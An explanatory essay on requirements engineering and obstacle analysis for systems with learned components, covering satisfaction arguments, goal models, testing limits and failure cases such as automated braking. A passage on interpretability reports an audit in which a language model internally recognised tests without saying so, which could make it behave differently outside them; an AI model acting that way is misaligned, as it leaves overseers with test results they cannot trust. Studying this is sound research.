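# Risk analysis in the requirements for AI systems: obstacle analysis and the effect of reduced human intervention

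## Requirements, goals and the assumptions behind them

Requirements engineering is the branch of software engineering concerned with what a system should achieve, and for whom, before anyone builds it. Requirements engineers study an existing situation and its problems, compare possible new systems, and write down the objectives, the division of work between people and machines, and the assumptions behind the plan. They also analyse risk by asking what could keep the system from meeting its objectives, how likely that is and how much harm would follow, and they change the requirements accordingly. They developed these methods for conventional software, in fields such as ambulance dispatching, and now also use them for systems that include a machine learning model, a program whose behaviour comes from data rather than from hand-written rules.

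In *Risk-driven Engineering of Requirements for Dependable Systems*, Axel van Lamsweerde uses "system" to mean the new software together with the people, devices and older programs around it. For a car that brakes by itself, the system includes the driver and the brakes.

### The world and the machine

*From Failure to Alignment* (Bennaceur, Rajbahadur and colleagues, 2026) reduces a car's automated braking system to two components. A detection component uses a trained model to find pedestrians in camera images and outputs each one with a confidence level. A braking controller, which is ordinary deterministic software, applies the brakes when the detection component reports a pedestrian within a set safety distance. The requirement is that the car does not hit anyone.

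That requirement is about people and cars on a road, but the software has no direct access to either. It receives pixel values and sends a brake command. Michael Jackson and Pamela Zave, then at AT&T Bell Laboratories, based their account of requirements on this gap. *Deriving Specifications from Requirements* (Jackson and Zave, 1995) works through the example of a turnstile at a zoo, where nobody should enter without paying. The computer that controls the turnstile gets a signal when a coin drops into the slot and when someone pushes the barrier, but not when a visitor enters. It can only lock or unlock the barrier and cannot make anyone pay, so a programmer cannot implement "entries never exceed payments" directly. But whatever the computer does, every entry begins with a push, and nobody can push a locked barrier. These two facts let the engineers replace the requirement about visitors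 with a rule about coins, pushes and locks.

The rule is a specification: it describes what the machine must do at its boundary with the world. Zave and Jackson's general relation, from a paper of 1997, is

D, S ⊨ R

where D stands for the domain assumptions (what is true of the world regardless of the machine), S for the specification and R for the requirements. The symbol ⊨ means "entails": in every situation in which all of D and S is true, R is true as well. Engineers call a derivation of this kind a satisfaction argument. D and S must also be consistent with each other, because contradictory statements entail anything at all.

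For the braking system, one version of the argument needs four statements to reach the requirement:

- **D, visibility:** a pedestrian in the car's path is visible in the camera image.
- **S, detection:** if the image shows a pedestrian within the safety distance, the detection component reports one.
- **S, braking:** if the detection component reports a pedestrian, the controller sends the brake command.
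- **D, stopping:** after a brake command, the car stops before it reaches the pedestrian.
- **R:** the car does not hit a pedestrian.

The two statements in S concern only images, reports and commands, so the argument also needs the two assumptions. The visibility assumption links what is on the road to the images, and the stopping assumption links the commands to what then happens on the road.

Now suppose there is thick fog. The image is a grey blur, so the detection component reports nothing and the controller sends no command. Both components have met their specifications, but the car hits someone. A programmer would find no bug in either component, because the false statement is in D.

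Accidents of this kind also happen to systems without machine learning. In 1993 Lufthansa Flight 2904 overran the runway at Warsaw, and the textbook chapter *Gathering Requirements* traces the crash to an assumption. The software was rightly required to keep the thrust reversers, which slow a plane after touchdown, from engaging in the air. Because it could not directly observe whether the plane was in the air, the designers had it infer this from sensors. It treated the plane as landed if each landing gear carried at least 6.3 tons or the wheels were turning faster than 72 knots. That day the wheels aquaplaned on the wet runway and the wind kept the weight off one landing gear, so for several seconds neither condition held, and the software blocked the reversers as specified. Van Lamsweerde, in *From Worlds to Machines*, says only that a wrong assumption "might" have caused the accident,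 but he also concludes that correct reasoning from a false assumption can kill people.

The visibility assumption also fails on real cars, in clearer conditions than fog. In *High-visibility clothing may thwart pedestrian crash prevention sensors* (2025), the American Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS) drove three 2023 models at 25 mph towards a dummy crossing the track, varying its clothing and the lighting. The Honda CR-V hit the dummy in 84% of runs and the Mazda CX-5 in 88%. Neither slowed when the dummy wore reflective strips on its limbs and joints, a pattern that helps human drivers recognise a person. The Subaru Forester avoided the dummy in every run but one. Three models and one adult dummy are a small sample, and the institute does not know why the strips caused trouble. However, later tests by the motoring organisation AAA also found that high-visibility clothing could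 prevent detection. *AAA: Pedestrian Safety Systems for Vehicles Improving*, in the *AASHTO Journal*, reports that cars avoided none of the night-time impacts in 2019 and 60% of them in 2025, but that the effect of high-visibility clothing still ranged from better avoidance to a complete loss of detection.

Which statement was false in those runs depends on what "visible" means. If it means that the person shows up in the image, the assumption may well have been true, and the detection component did not meet its specification. Bennaceur and colleagues instead define it as perceptible by the system, which makes the assumption itself false. Their definition keeps the argument valid, but nobody can check the assumption by looking at the road, because its truth now depends on what the trained model can recognise.

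### Goals and who is responsible for them

A real system has hundreds of statements like these five, and engineers need a way to see which depend on which. One way is goal modelling. Bennaceur and colleagues use a version called KAOS, which van Lamsweerde helped to develop.

A goal is a statement of what the whole system should achieve or maintain. An agent is any active part of the system that can take responsibility for a goal, whether a person, a device or a program. Broad goals need several agents to cooperate, so engineers break them into smaller goals until each can be assigned to a single agent. A goal assigned to the software being built is a requirement, while a goal assigned to any other agent is an expectation, such as "the driver keeps the camera lens clean". The software cannot enforce an expectation, so someone has to write a procedure, train people or accept that the expectation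 will sometimes not be met.

Goals, requirements and expectations are prescriptive, meaning that they state how things should be. A domain property is a descriptive statement about the world that engineers take to hold whatever the software does, for instance that a car needs a longer distance to stop on a wet road. Stakeholders can argue over a goal or weaken it, but they cannot negotiate a domain property. Van Lamsweerde uses the term "domain hypothesis" for descriptive assumptions that are not laws of nature and could turn out false. "The pedestrian is visible" is a domain hypothesis in this sense, although Bennaceur and colleagues classify it as a domain property.

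Goal modellers use the word "requirement" more narrowly than Zave and Jackson do. In their relation, R covers any wish about the world, which a goal modeller would call a goal. S corresponds roughly to the goal modeller's requirements, and expectations count among the assumptions, under D.

A goal model is a graph that connects all these statements. The small one that Bennaceur and colleagues draw for a pedestrian crossing has this core:

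| Statement | Kind | Responsible |
|---|---|---|
| Pedestrians cross safely | Top goal | All agents together |
| Always detect a pedestrian crossing | Requirement | Detection component |
| If a pedestrian is crossing, brake | Requirement | Braking controller |
| The crossing is visible | Domain property | Nobody |

The lower three statements form an AND-refinement of the top goal, so if all of them hold, the top goal holds. An OR-refinement lists alternatives, any one of which is enough. For example, an engineer could add a second branch to this model in which the detection component sounds a warning and the driver brakes. In that branch, an expectation on the driver would replace the requirement on the controller, while the visibility assumption would not change. A goal model represents choices about how much to automate as choices between branches whose lowest-level goals are assigned to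 different agents.

Engineers can check a refinement with the same entailment as before. If G₁ to Gₙ are the subgoals of a goal G, and Dom is the set of known domain properties, the refinement is complete when

{G₁, …, Gₙ, Dom} ⊨ G

A refinement must also be free of contradiction and minimal, meaning that G no longer follows if any subgoal is left out. Incomplete refinements are the dangerous ones, because they leave a requirement or an assumption unwritten. This happens easily. In the crossing model, if "brake" means only that the controller sends a command, the three lower statements do not guarantee a safe crossing, because none of them ensures that the car can stop in the distance it has.

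Goals also differ in form. An Achieve goal requires a condition to become true eventually, often within a deadline, once another condition holds. For example, the car must stop once the detection component reports a pedestrian. A Maintain goal requires a good condition to persist or, in its negative form (Avoid), a bad one never to occur. A soft goal, such as smooth braking, has no sharp line between met and unmet, and engineers use it to choose between designs. A system satisfies an Achieve or Maintain goal only if the goal allows every behaviour the system could show.

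### Risk and the over-ideal system

In this setting, a risk is the possibility that an uncertain event reduces the satisfaction of a goal. Engineers measure it by its likelihood and by the severity of the loss. The likelihood of the event differs from the likelihood that it leads to a loss. In van Lamsweerde's example, an ambulance's satellite navigation may fail, but a crew that knows the district will still find its way. In the braking example, fog may be common on a road but collisions in fog still rare if hardly anyone crosses there on foot. Severity there also depends on speed, since the same missed detection may cause a bruise at walking pace but could kill at 25 mph.

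Engineers can't estimate a risk that nobody has thought of. *Handling Obstacles in Goal-Oriented Requirements Engineering*, by van Lamsweerde and Letier, argues that people routinely overlook risks because first sketches of a system are too ideal. An editor planning software for a scientific journal writes that reviewers return their reports within four weeks. The designers of a meeting scheduler assume that participants read their email. A sketch of a dispatching system has an ambulance sent promptly to each incident and leaves out the confused caller who gives the wrong street. These statements are reasonable as wishes, but they do harm when engineers treat them as facts. If the plan for a car states as a fact that "the pedestrian is visible", nobody has a reason to write a requirement for what the car should do when that is false. Van Lamsweerde and Letier therefore propose obstacle analysis,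 a method of going through the goals and identifying the conditions that could prevent each one from being met.

It is harder to say how much damage missing requirements do. Van Lamsweerde calls them the major cause of software failure, but the figures he cites in an earlier survey, *Requirements Engineering in the Year 00*, suggest a smaller role. In the 1990s, managers at 350 American companies were asked why their projects had failed. They blamed poor requirements of some kind in about half of their answers, but incomplete requirements in only 12%, slightly less often than a lack of user involvement. These figures are old and reflect managers' opinions. *Requirements Engineering in the Year 00* also cites a study by Robyn Lutz that bears more directly on safety. She examined the software errors themselves on NASA's Voyager and Galileo spacecraft and found that mistakes in the functional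 and interface requirements were the primary cause of safety-related faults.

This early search is still necessary even if the finished product will be tested. Most tests check a program against its specification, and a program built on a false assumption can pass all of them, as the Warsaw software presumably would have. Track trials compare the product with the world, but only in conditions that someone thought to set up. The CR-V had earned an "advanced" rating in IIHS's standard night-time test, in which the dummies wore black shirts and blue trousers, but the same model did not slow at all for dummies wearing reflective strips.

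The other difference is how much the engineers can still change. By the time a product exists, they have already decided what the software does and what it leaves to people. Van Lamsweerde illustrates this with an automatic handbrake. The car should release the brake when the driver wants to start, and the designers plan to infer this from a rise in engine speed. But switching on the air conditioning also raises the engine speed, so on a hot day the car could release the handbrake by mistake. This is easy to fix while the design is still on paper, because the engineers can rule out the air-conditioning case, or drop the inference and give the driver a button or a voice command. Once the cars are on the road, adding a button requires a recall. Early analysis is limited, however, because it works on descriptions. Engineers can use it to identify the question of reflective clothing, but they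 have to test the actual detector to answer it.

### How training produces a component

The detection component is a learned component, a part of the system whose behaviour comes from training on data rather than from handwritten rules for telling a pedestrian from a lamp post. Engineers collect images, people mark the pedestrians in them, and the team divides the images into a training set and a test set. In training, an algorithm runs the model on the training images, compares the output with the marks and slightly adjusts the model's internal numbers, often many millions of them, to reduce the error. It repeats this until the error stops falling. The engineers then run the model on the test set, which they kept out of training, and count how often it is right. The resulting rate, such as 98 pedestrians found out of 100, holds for images like those in the test set. "If the image shows a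 pedestrian, the detection component reports one" therefore remains something the engineers aim for, and the satisfaction argument needs another domain assumption, that conditions on the road will resemble those in the data.

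## Three reasons why learned components are hard to specify and test

An engineer could check a handwritten detection component for the braking system against its specification by reading the code. For a trained detector, the engineer has only a test score, and non-determinism, opacity and unseen situations all make it harder to judge how much that score proves. Each of the three undermines a different part of D, S ⊨ R, though people often group them together as "unpredictability".

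### Non-determinism

A program is deterministic if the same input always gives the same output. Programs built on language models usually aren't deterministic. At each step the model computes a probability for every word fragment that could come next, and the program draws one at random, so the same question can get different answers. Engineers can remove most of this variation by always taking the most likely fragment. A pedestrian detector normally makes no random draws, so it gives the same output whenever it receives exactly the same pixel values.

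A component that samples its output at random meets its specification, S, only with some probability. The argument holds only if S is true in every situation, so engineers have to include a probability in the requirement as well. They also have to repeat their tests. If a component gets a certain request wrong in 1% of draws, a single test of that request will pass 99% of the time, but if users make the same request 100 times, the chance of at least one wrong answer is 63%.

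Training is usually random too, even when the finished model is not. The algorithm starts from random internal numbers and goes through the training images in a random order, and both depend on a starting value called the random seed. Training on the same images with different seeds produces different models. S may be true of one and false of another, so engineers cannot apply the evidence they gathered for the old model to a retrained one. Fixing the seed helps them reproduce a model, but adding new images still changes the result.

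People also call a model "non-deterministic" when a tiny change in its input causes a large change in its output, although this involves no chance. *Machine Learning with Requirements* (Giunchiglia, Imrie and colleagues) shows a model that labelled a traffic light as red and, one video frame later, as both red and green. *Assurance of AI Systems From a Dependability Perspective* (Bloomfield and Rushby, 2024) describes this lack of robustness as the most widely recognised hazard of learned perception. Attackers can exploit it with small stickers that make a classifier misread a traffic sign.

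It can also arise without an attacker. In March 2018 an Uber test car in Arizona killed a woman who was walking a bicycle across the road. The car's sensors had detected her 5.6 seconds before the impact. The software classified her as a vehicle, then as "other", then as a vehicle again. It alternated between the two for about a second, then changed to bicycle, unknown and bicycle again, so it never determined where she was heading. Bloomfield and Rushby attribute this partly to the classifiers and partly to a poor method of combining the sensors, which relied first on one and then on another.

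A fully deterministic component can still behave like this, and it would flicker in the same way if engineers replayed the recording. The landing software on the Lufthansa plane at Warsaw changed its output at a wheel speed of 72 knots, so a tester could check that boundary by trying 71 and 73. Nobody knows where the corresponding boundaries lie in a trained detector, so a correct output for one image is weak evidence that S holds for an almost identical one.

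### Opacity

A component is opaque if no rule that a person could review explains its outputs. A program that uses random numbers can still be easy to read, whereas a deterministic detector with millions of internal numbers is opaque. The Warsaw rule was wrong for a wet runway, but it was written down, so a reviewer who knew about aquaplaning could have objected to it. If a detector misses people wearing reflective strips, it has no written rule about the strips for a reviewer to find.

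Bloomfield and Rushby distinguish two checks that engineers make on a critical system. One is whether the specification, given the assumptions about the environment, is enough to meet the requirements (D, S ⊨ R). The other is whether the program meets the specification. If a component is opaque, engineers can still show that S would be sufficient if it were true, but the second check is harder because they cannot establish S by inspecting the component.

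Interpretability researchers try to reduce opacity by finding out what a network's internal numbers represent and how they produce an output. Anthropic's team long aimed to explain networks completely, by breaking them down into understandable parts and describing how the parts work together. *Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 3 December 2026) reports that the team has shifted towards research that should help safety work immediately or within 6 to 18 months. This includes detecting misaligned behaviour that a model does not mention in its written reasoning, and tracing unwanted behaviour to its causes. One motive is that written reasoning may become less informative. Claude Mythos 5.2, for example, is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out the steps. A year earlier, *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (Nanda, Engels et al., 2025)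 described a similar move by Google DeepMind's interpretability team, away from "ambitious reverse-engineering".

Some newer tools translate a model's internal activity into words. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) trained one copy of a language model to describe that activity and another to reconstruct the activity from the description. In an audit of Claude Opus 4.6, they found cases where the model's internal activity represented the situation as a test but its output did not mention this. This matters for requirements that are checked by testing, because a model that can detect tests may behave differently outside them, and its test results would then be poor evidence of its behaviour in use. The training rewards accurate reconstruction but does not explicitly reward faithful explanation,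 so the descriptions need checking, and the team compared its findings with those of other methods.

Cammarata, of the interpretability company Goodfire, is more hopeful about understanding whole networks. *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* (October 2026) proposes as a working hypothesis that researchers can now understand most individual neurons, a network's basic computing units, even in models with trillions of internal numbers. Its evidence includes an older image model whose last layer had seemed almost entirely uninterpretable. After ordinary improvements to the model's design, at least 99% of the neurons in that layer were easy to interpret.

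If the hypothesis is right, opacity is partly temporary, but a reviewer who knows what each neuron responds to still has no rule for "pedestrian" to compare with S. Bloomfield and Rushby judged in 2025 that progress in linking concepts to groups of neurons was some way from the understanding that critical systems need, and none of the work from 2026 provides such a rule.

### Unseen situations

Distribution shift is a difference between the situations in which developers trained and tested a model and those it encounters in use. It violates the assumption in D that conditions on the road will resemble those in the data. If all the training images come from clear days, light fog is a shift, even when a human driver could still see the pedestrian. The detector may still have met its specification on every kind of image in the test set.

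The mismatch can be hard to notice because the test set usually comes from the same source as the training set. Giunchiglia and colleagues describe models that were trained early in the COVID-19 pandemic to recognise the disease in chest scans. For comparison, developers used a common set of scans without COVID-19 that all came from children, so the models learned to tell adults from children. Such a model could score very well on test images from the same two groups and still be useless for identifying which adults had COVID-19.

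Here a model can do well on the data by relying on the wrong clue, so any model trained on them would probably go wrong in much the same way. D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020), in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, call this a structural failure and argue that it explains only some of the cases in which models disappoint in use. They describe another cause, underspecification. A training procedure is underspecified if it could produce many different models that do about equally well, and nearly as well as possible, on new data from the same source as the training data. The equation x + y = 10 is underspecified in the same sense, because many pairs of numbers solve it.

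The members of F\* can rely on different clues. One detector may recognise pedestrians mainly by their outline and another by their legs. Both may find 98 out of 100 pedestrians in the test set but perform very differently in knee-high snow. The training procedure has no basis for selecting the better one, because it uses only a score on which they are equal.

To find out how common this is, D'Amour and colleagues trained production-grade models for computer vision, medical imaging, language processing and predictions from health records. They repeated the training, changing only arbitrary choices such as the random seed, and then stress-tested the resulting models. Some tests compared performance across groups of people or types of example, while others added noise to the inputs or changed one feature of an input to see whether the output changed when it should not. The models had equivalent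 scores on ordinary tests, but their stress-test results diverged in all four fields. If the data alone had been at fault, the models' performance should have dropped by similar amounts.

Underspecification means that the ordinary test cannot show which of two models is better suited to use. It is easily confused with the randomness of training, which explains why the models differ. It is also distinct from distribution shift, but it causes trouble only when a shift occurs, because all members of F\* perform about equally well on familiar data. Once the assumption in D that no shift occurs is false, whether S still holds depends on which model training produced.

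According to the study, a better-behaved model need not have a lower score on ordinary tests, so developers may be able to train several models, stress-test them and keep the best without losing accuracy. But they can test only for conditions they have thought of, and they might overlook one such as snow.

### How far testing can go

Suppose that a component fails in a fraction p of situations and that engineers run n independent tests. The chance that every test passes is (1 − p)ⁿ. After a clean run, the engineers can rule out values of p so high that such a run would have been a fluke. By the usual convention, they draw the line where the chance of a clean run is 5%:

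(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

Taking logarithms gives n · ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05, which is about −3. For small p, ln(1 − p) is close to −p, so

p ≈ 3/n

If a learned component passes 3,000 tests without a failure, the 95% upper bound on its failure rate is about 1 in 1,000. To lower that bound to 1 in a million, engineers would need 3 million tests without a failure.

The tests must also be independent, and a hundred successive video frames of the same pedestrian are not a hundred independent tests. Most importantly, the bound applies only to the mix of situations that the engineers tested. Suppose 1% of real use is of a kind missing from the tests, perhaps pedestrians in reflective clothing, and the detector fails in 20% of those cases. They alone contribute

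0.01 × 0.20 = 0.002

or 2 failures in 1,000, twice the bound that the tests seemed to establish. Another 27,000 clean tests of the old mix would lower the calculated bound to 1 in 10,000 and leave these failures exactly as they were. A better choice of tests would have revealed them. Out of 3,000 cases drawn at random from real use, about 30 would have been of the missing kind and about 6 of those would have failed. The chance of a clean run would have been only about 1 in 400.

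Drawing such a sample is hard in practice. Bloomfield and Rushby warn that even a failure rate of 1 in 1,000 is difficult to establish by testing. Engineers need an accurate picture of how people will use the system, and they must sample from it properly, reproduce the real environment and judge correctly whether each test passed. They also have to assume that the future will resemble the past, although roads, users and software all change.

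Critical systems would need far more testing than is feasible. Regulators expect a type of airliner to have no catastrophic failure during the life of its fleet, which Bloomfield and Rushby translate into at most about one per billion flying hours. They explain that if a system has run for n hours without failure and nothing else is known about it, it has about an even chance of running for another n. Testing for a billion hours would take around 115,000 years, or more than a century with 1,000 copies running day and night. Reaching the 95% bound calculated above would take three times as long.

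Targets for self-driving cars may be just as strict. American drivers have a little over 10 fatal accidents per billion miles. Herbert Diess, then the head of Volkswagen, thought the public would not accept self-driving cars that were only ten times safer than human drivers. Germany has about 3,200 road deaths a year, and he said even 320 caused by driverless cars would be a disaster. Bloomfield and Rushby therefore find it plausible that the cars will have to be 100 or even 1,000 times safer.

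Airliners do meet their target, because their makers don't rely on tests alone. They also examine the design and the code to build confidence that few or no faults remain. If this makes engineers 95% confident that a system has no faults, then after n hours without failure they can expect about 10n more. A small first fleet might fly 100,000 hours in its first year, which 10,000 hours of failure-free testing would support. Each year of flying without failure then supports a larger number of hours the next year.

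Because a learned component is opaque, its developers lack most of this extra knowledge and are left with the even odds. This is Bloomfield and Rushby's main argument against relying on tests. They recommend trusting the learned component as little as possible and surrounding it with simpler parts that engineers can check by conventional methods. For instance, an ordinary navigation system can override a learned controller whenever a drone is about to leave its permitted airspace.

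This works less well for the braking system, because any safeguard against missed pedestrians must itself detect pedestrians, which normally requires a trained model. A second detector would help. If each detector missed 1 pedestrian in 10,000 and their failures were independent, both would miss only 1 in 100 million. But engineers have no feasible way to verify that independence, and a scene that causes one detector to fail may well cause the other to fail too. In San Francisco, a car with a human driver hit a pedestrian and threw the victim under the wheels of a self-driving taxi. Bloomfield and Rushby doubt that any test set included such a case.

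Their argument is strong for components that must fail extremely rarely because a failure could kill someone. It shows that testing cannot establish that these components are safe enough, not that they are unsafe. The argument is weaker where one failure in 1,000 uses is tolerable, as it might be for a program that sorts photographs, because a sufficiently large and representative sample can show whether the program is that reliable.

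### What engineers struggle to write down

To test a component, engineers also have to specify what counts as correct. In *How Mature is Requirements Engineering for AI-based Systems?*, Umm-e-Habiba, Haug and colleagues (2024) mapped the research on such problems up to July 2023. From 1,790 search results and the works these cited, they selected 126 papers and identified 27 challenges, which they sorted into nine groups. The largest group was specification. The papers report that engineers find it hard to write concrete requirements before the data exist, and that a small change to one requirement can drastically alter others. Explainability was another frequent problem, partly because people disagree about what the word means. The distance between the specialists who build models and the people who use them was also a frequent problem.

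A count of papers shows what researchers write about, which may differ from what most often goes wrong in projects, and many of the proposed solutions have not yet been tried in industry. Still, Umm-e-Habiba and colleagues found new practices for analysing requirements in 33 of the papers, but new ways of validating them (checking that they are the right requirements) in only eight.

Learned components are hard to specify partly because some of the words in their requirements are hard to define. *Specifying Safety Requirements for Machine Learning Components in Autonomous Systems* (Shahbeigi and Hawkins, 2025), a survey from the University of York, treats "pedestrian" as a concept that nobody can fully specify. A dictionary definition will not settle whether a detector should report a child in a pushchair, someone climbing out of a car or a reflection in a shop window. Engineers instead give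 the detector examples that people have labelled, and people label inconsistently. In one experiment that the survey cites, people labelled a set of web pages twice, four weeks apart, and on average only 81% of their second labels matched their first. People may well label pedestrians more consistently, but engineers also use the labels in the test set to decide whether S is true, so errors in those labels make the test score unreliable.

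"Robust" is also hard to define. Shahbeigi and Hawkins found no agreed formal definition, and researchers use the term when studying different problems, such as image noise in vision and typing errors in language. One proposal uses people as the benchmark, so that if a human driver can still recognise an object after a change to the image, the model should too. How serious an error is also depends on where it happens. Missing a speed-limit sign matters less on an empty motorway than on a busy one, so a high overall detection rate does not guarantee safe operation.

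The survey recommends partial specification, in which engineers write down what they can state with certainty and leave the rest to training. Giunchiglia and colleagues show the value and limits of this using a set of 22 driving videos with 243 logical rules about labels, for example that a traffic light cannot move and cannot be red and green at once. Researchers trained six advanced models on the videos without using the rules. Whatever threshold they set for accepting a label, at least 89% of the predictions broke at least one rule. Some of the human labels in the training data broke rules too. Engineers can catch such errors with a simple program, and some existing models are built so that they cannot break the rules. But the rules only exclude impossible combinations, so a model that labels a red light only as green breaks none of them.

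Engineers must also connect each requirement on the model to the safety of the whole system. Shahbeigi and Hawkins found the fewest practical solutions for this task. They later attempted it with colleagues in *A Case Study on Defining Traceable Machine Learning Safety Requirements* (2025), which considers a car that keeps itself in the centre of its lane on an American highway. A trained model finds the lane markings in camera images, a tracker uses them to estimate the car's position, and a controller steers.

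A conventional requirement for the model would read roughly: when lane markings are visible, the detector shall output their positions to the tracker. This gives a developer no idea how accurate the positions must be, how often the detector may fail or in what conditions. The team therefore adds these elements to the sentence: the context, a measurable quantity, a limit, the number of images over which the limit applies, a permitted probability of failure and a level of confidence. They then work downwards from the car to the model:

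| Level | Main requirements |
|---|---|
| Whole car | Stay within the safe area of the road, with a failure probability below 10⁻⁸ per hour |
| Perception | Do not misjudge the sideways position by more than 0.66 m for more than 143 images in a row, with a failure probability of 4.7 × 10⁻⁹ per hour |
| Trained model | Accuracy of at least 0.889, recall above 0.910 and precision above 0.995 |

Accuracy is the share of the model's decisions that are right. Recall is the share of real markings that the model finds, and precision is the share of reported markings that are real. Developers can measure all three in an afternoon, but nobody can measure a rate of 10⁻⁸ per hour by driving. The method's value therefore depends on the steps between the levels.

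One of those steps is weak. Shahbeigi and colleagues assume that errors in successive images reinforce each other by a factor of 1.05 per image, and calculate that the model may be wrong in at most 2.7% of images, which requires an accuracy of 0.973. They then lower the requirement to 0.889, which permits errors in 11.1% of images, about four times as many. They justify this in a single sentence, citing validation results and safeguards elsewhere in the design. The safeguards may well make up the difference, but readers cannot check this because the paper leaves the full derivations to later work.

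Different patterns of error can produce the same accuracy. If errors are scattered over a long drive, the tracker can bridge the gaps, but if the model fails on every image of one worn stretch of road, the car may leave its lane. Shahbeigi and colleagues call the second kind of failure systematic and conclude that no permitted probability of failure can cover it, because the failure is certain in the conditions that trigger it. Developers have to find those conditions and remove the fault.

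They organise the search around the operational design domain, the stated range of conditions in which the system is meant to work. They divide it into smaller sets of conditions, for example starting with sunshine and then adding rain, and attach requirements to each set until the whole domain is covered. They leave out anything that should not affect the model, such as air temperature, but record the omission so that others can question it. When the team discovers a condition that does matter, they add it and revise the requirements. The procedure depends on experts to recognise which conditions matter, and the paper provides no systematic way to find the ones they overlook.

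## What an obstacle is and how obstacles are found

Engineers often rely on experts to recognise the conditions in which a system could fail. Obstacle analysis is a more systematic way to find these conditions. Engineers take one goal at a time, suppose the system has not met it, and work backwards to the conditions that could have caused the failure.

Colin Potts introduced the idea of obstacles in 1995 and looked for them informally, by thinking through scenarios in which people and software interact. In *Integrating obstacles in goal-driven requirements engineering*, van Lamsweerde and Letier (1998) defined obstacles precisely and proposed formal techniques for finding them. Their longer 2000 paper, *Handling Obstacles in Goal-Oriented Requirements Engineering*, added a test of completeness, many more patterns and a case study of London's ambulance service.

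### The definition

Let G be a goal and Dom the set of known domain properties. A condition O is an obstacle to G if

{O, Dom} ⊨ ¬G (obstruction)

{O, Dom} ⊭ false (domain-consistency)

The symbol ¬ means "not", and ⊭ means "does not entail". The first line means that the system fails to meet G whenever O occurs while the domain properties are true. The second means that O does not contradict those properties, so it can occur. G may be a high-level goal, a requirement on the software or an expectation on a person or device.

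Van Lamsweerde and Letier write goals and obstacles in temporal logic, which adds symbols for time to ordinary logic:

| Symbol | Meaning |
|---|---|
| P ∧ Q | P and Q are both true |
| P ∨ Q | At least one of P and Q is true |
| P → Q | If P is true, Q is true |
| P ↔ Q | P is true exactly when Q is true |
| ○P | P is true at the next moment |
| ◊P | P is true now or at some later moment |
| □P | P is true now and at every later moment |
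| P ⇒ Q | At every moment, if P is true, Q is true |
| P U Q | Q becomes true now or later, and P stays true until then |

In lecture slides from 2012, van Lamsweerde gives a small example about trains:

- **G:** StopSignal ⇒ TrainStops. Whenever the signal is at stop, the train stops.
- **Dom:** TrainStops ⇒ DriverResponds. A train stops at the signal only if the driver responds.
- **O:** ◊(StopSignal ∧ ¬DriverResponds). At some moment the signal is at stop and the driver does not respond.

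If O occurs, the domain property implies that the train does not stop, so O obstructs G. Nothing in Dom rules out an unresponsive driver, so O is also consistent with the domain. G must hold at every moment, so a failure at a single moment, expressed by ◊, is enough to violate it.

### Conditions that fall outside the definition

The consistency condition rules out events that would violate a goal but cannot occur. Van Lamsweerde and Letier consider a device that must raise an alarm whenever it is running and its pressure is too low. An engineer might propose as an obstacle that the alarm stays silent when pressure is low during start-up, and that at some moment the device is both running and starting up with low pressure. This would violate the goal, but the device is never in both modes at the same time. Without the consistency condition, every impossible event would be an obstacle to every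 goal, because a contradiction entails anything. The check depends on Dom being accurate. If a fault could leave the real device in both modes, the engineer would have dismissed a real danger.

A condition may also make failure likelier without guaranteeing it. Rain makes aquaplaning more likely, but a plane's wheels usually do turn on a wet runway. Rain is therefore not an obstacle to the assumption that the wheels turn while the plane is moving along the runway, whereas aquaplaning is. Van Lamsweerde later relaxed the definition so that engineers could work with probabilities:

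P(¬G | O, Dom) > 0

This means that if O occurs, the probability that the goal fails is above zero. Rain now counts as an obstacle, but so does the day being Tuesday if the goal can fail on a Tuesday, because the formula does not require O to make failure more likely. The relaxed definition is therefore useful only with estimates of how much each condition affects the probability of failure.

Finally, obstacle analysis can reveal dangers only to goals that someone has written down, so a component can malfunction without obstructing any goal in the model. Suppose the car's pedestrian detector sometimes reports a pedestrian on an empty road. Every goal in the model of the pedestrian crossing concerns people who are actually crossing, so a false report obstructs none of these goals. Yet the car may brake sharply, and the driver behind may run into it. The false report becomes an obstacle once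 the engineers add a goal that the car brakes only when there is a reason to.

An obstacle can also occur without any software malfunction. At Warsaw, the program did what its specification required, and the obstacle was aquaplaning.

Van Lamsweerde and Letier use "obstacle" as a general term that covers several older ones. Hazards are obstacles to safety goals, threats are obstacles to security goals, and inaccuracies are obstacles to accuracy goals, which require the software's record of the world to match the world. An obstacle can belong to more than one category. Recording an ambulance in the wrong street is an inaccuracy, and it is also a hazard if the dispatching system then sends a crew that is too far away. Knowing a goal's category helps engineers decide what to look for. For a goal of keeping patient records confidential, for example, they would look for ways someone could disclose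 them.

### Obstacle trees and completeness

Engineers arrange obstacles in an obstacle tree. Its root is the negation of a goal, and its branches break this down into more specific conditions. Van Lamsweerde draws one for the goal that an ambulance reaches the scene in time once a dispatcher has sent it:

- **The ambulance does not reach the scene in time**
  - It gets lost
    - The crew does not know the area AND
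    - The satellite navigation is not working
  - OR it is stuck in a traffic jam
  - OR it breaks down

AND and OR work as they do in a goal model. Engineers keep breaking obstacles down until they reach conditions whose likelihood they can judge. Strictly, "it gets lost" belongs in this tree only if a lost ambulance never arrives in time. If some lost ambulances still arrive in time, the condition is an obstacle only in the relaxed, probabilistic sense.

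Van Lamsweerde and Letier recommend building trees for the lowest goals in the goal model, those assigned to single agents. It is easier to see what could stop one crew from driving to one address than what could stop a city from having a good ambulance service.

A tree is useful for critical goals only if it leaves little out. A set of obstacles O₁ to Oₙ is domain-complete for G if

{¬O₁, …, ¬Oₙ, Dom} ⊨ G

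In words, if none of the obstacles occurs and the domain properties are true, the system is certain to meet the goal.

Van Lamsweerde and Letier test this on a simplified version of the landing software, in which the plane infers that it is on the runway from its wheels alone. The assumption is that whenever the plane is moving on the runway, its wheels are turning. Three domain properties state what this requires: the wheels must be out, they must not be blocked, and the plane must not be aquaplaning. Each gives an obstacle. Whether the three obstacles are complete depends on a fourth property:

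*If the plane is moving on the runway and its wheels are out, not blocked and not aquaplaning, the wheels are turning.*

If Dom contains this statement, the set is complete. If not, there may be another reason why the wheels are not turning. The engineers can add the remaining case as a new obstacle, in which the plane is moving and none of the three obstacles has occurred, but the wheels still do not turn. This always makes the set complete, but the new obstacle is of little use to a designer because it doesn't identify what went wrong. The engineers therefore check whether this case is possible and, if so, look for specific causes.

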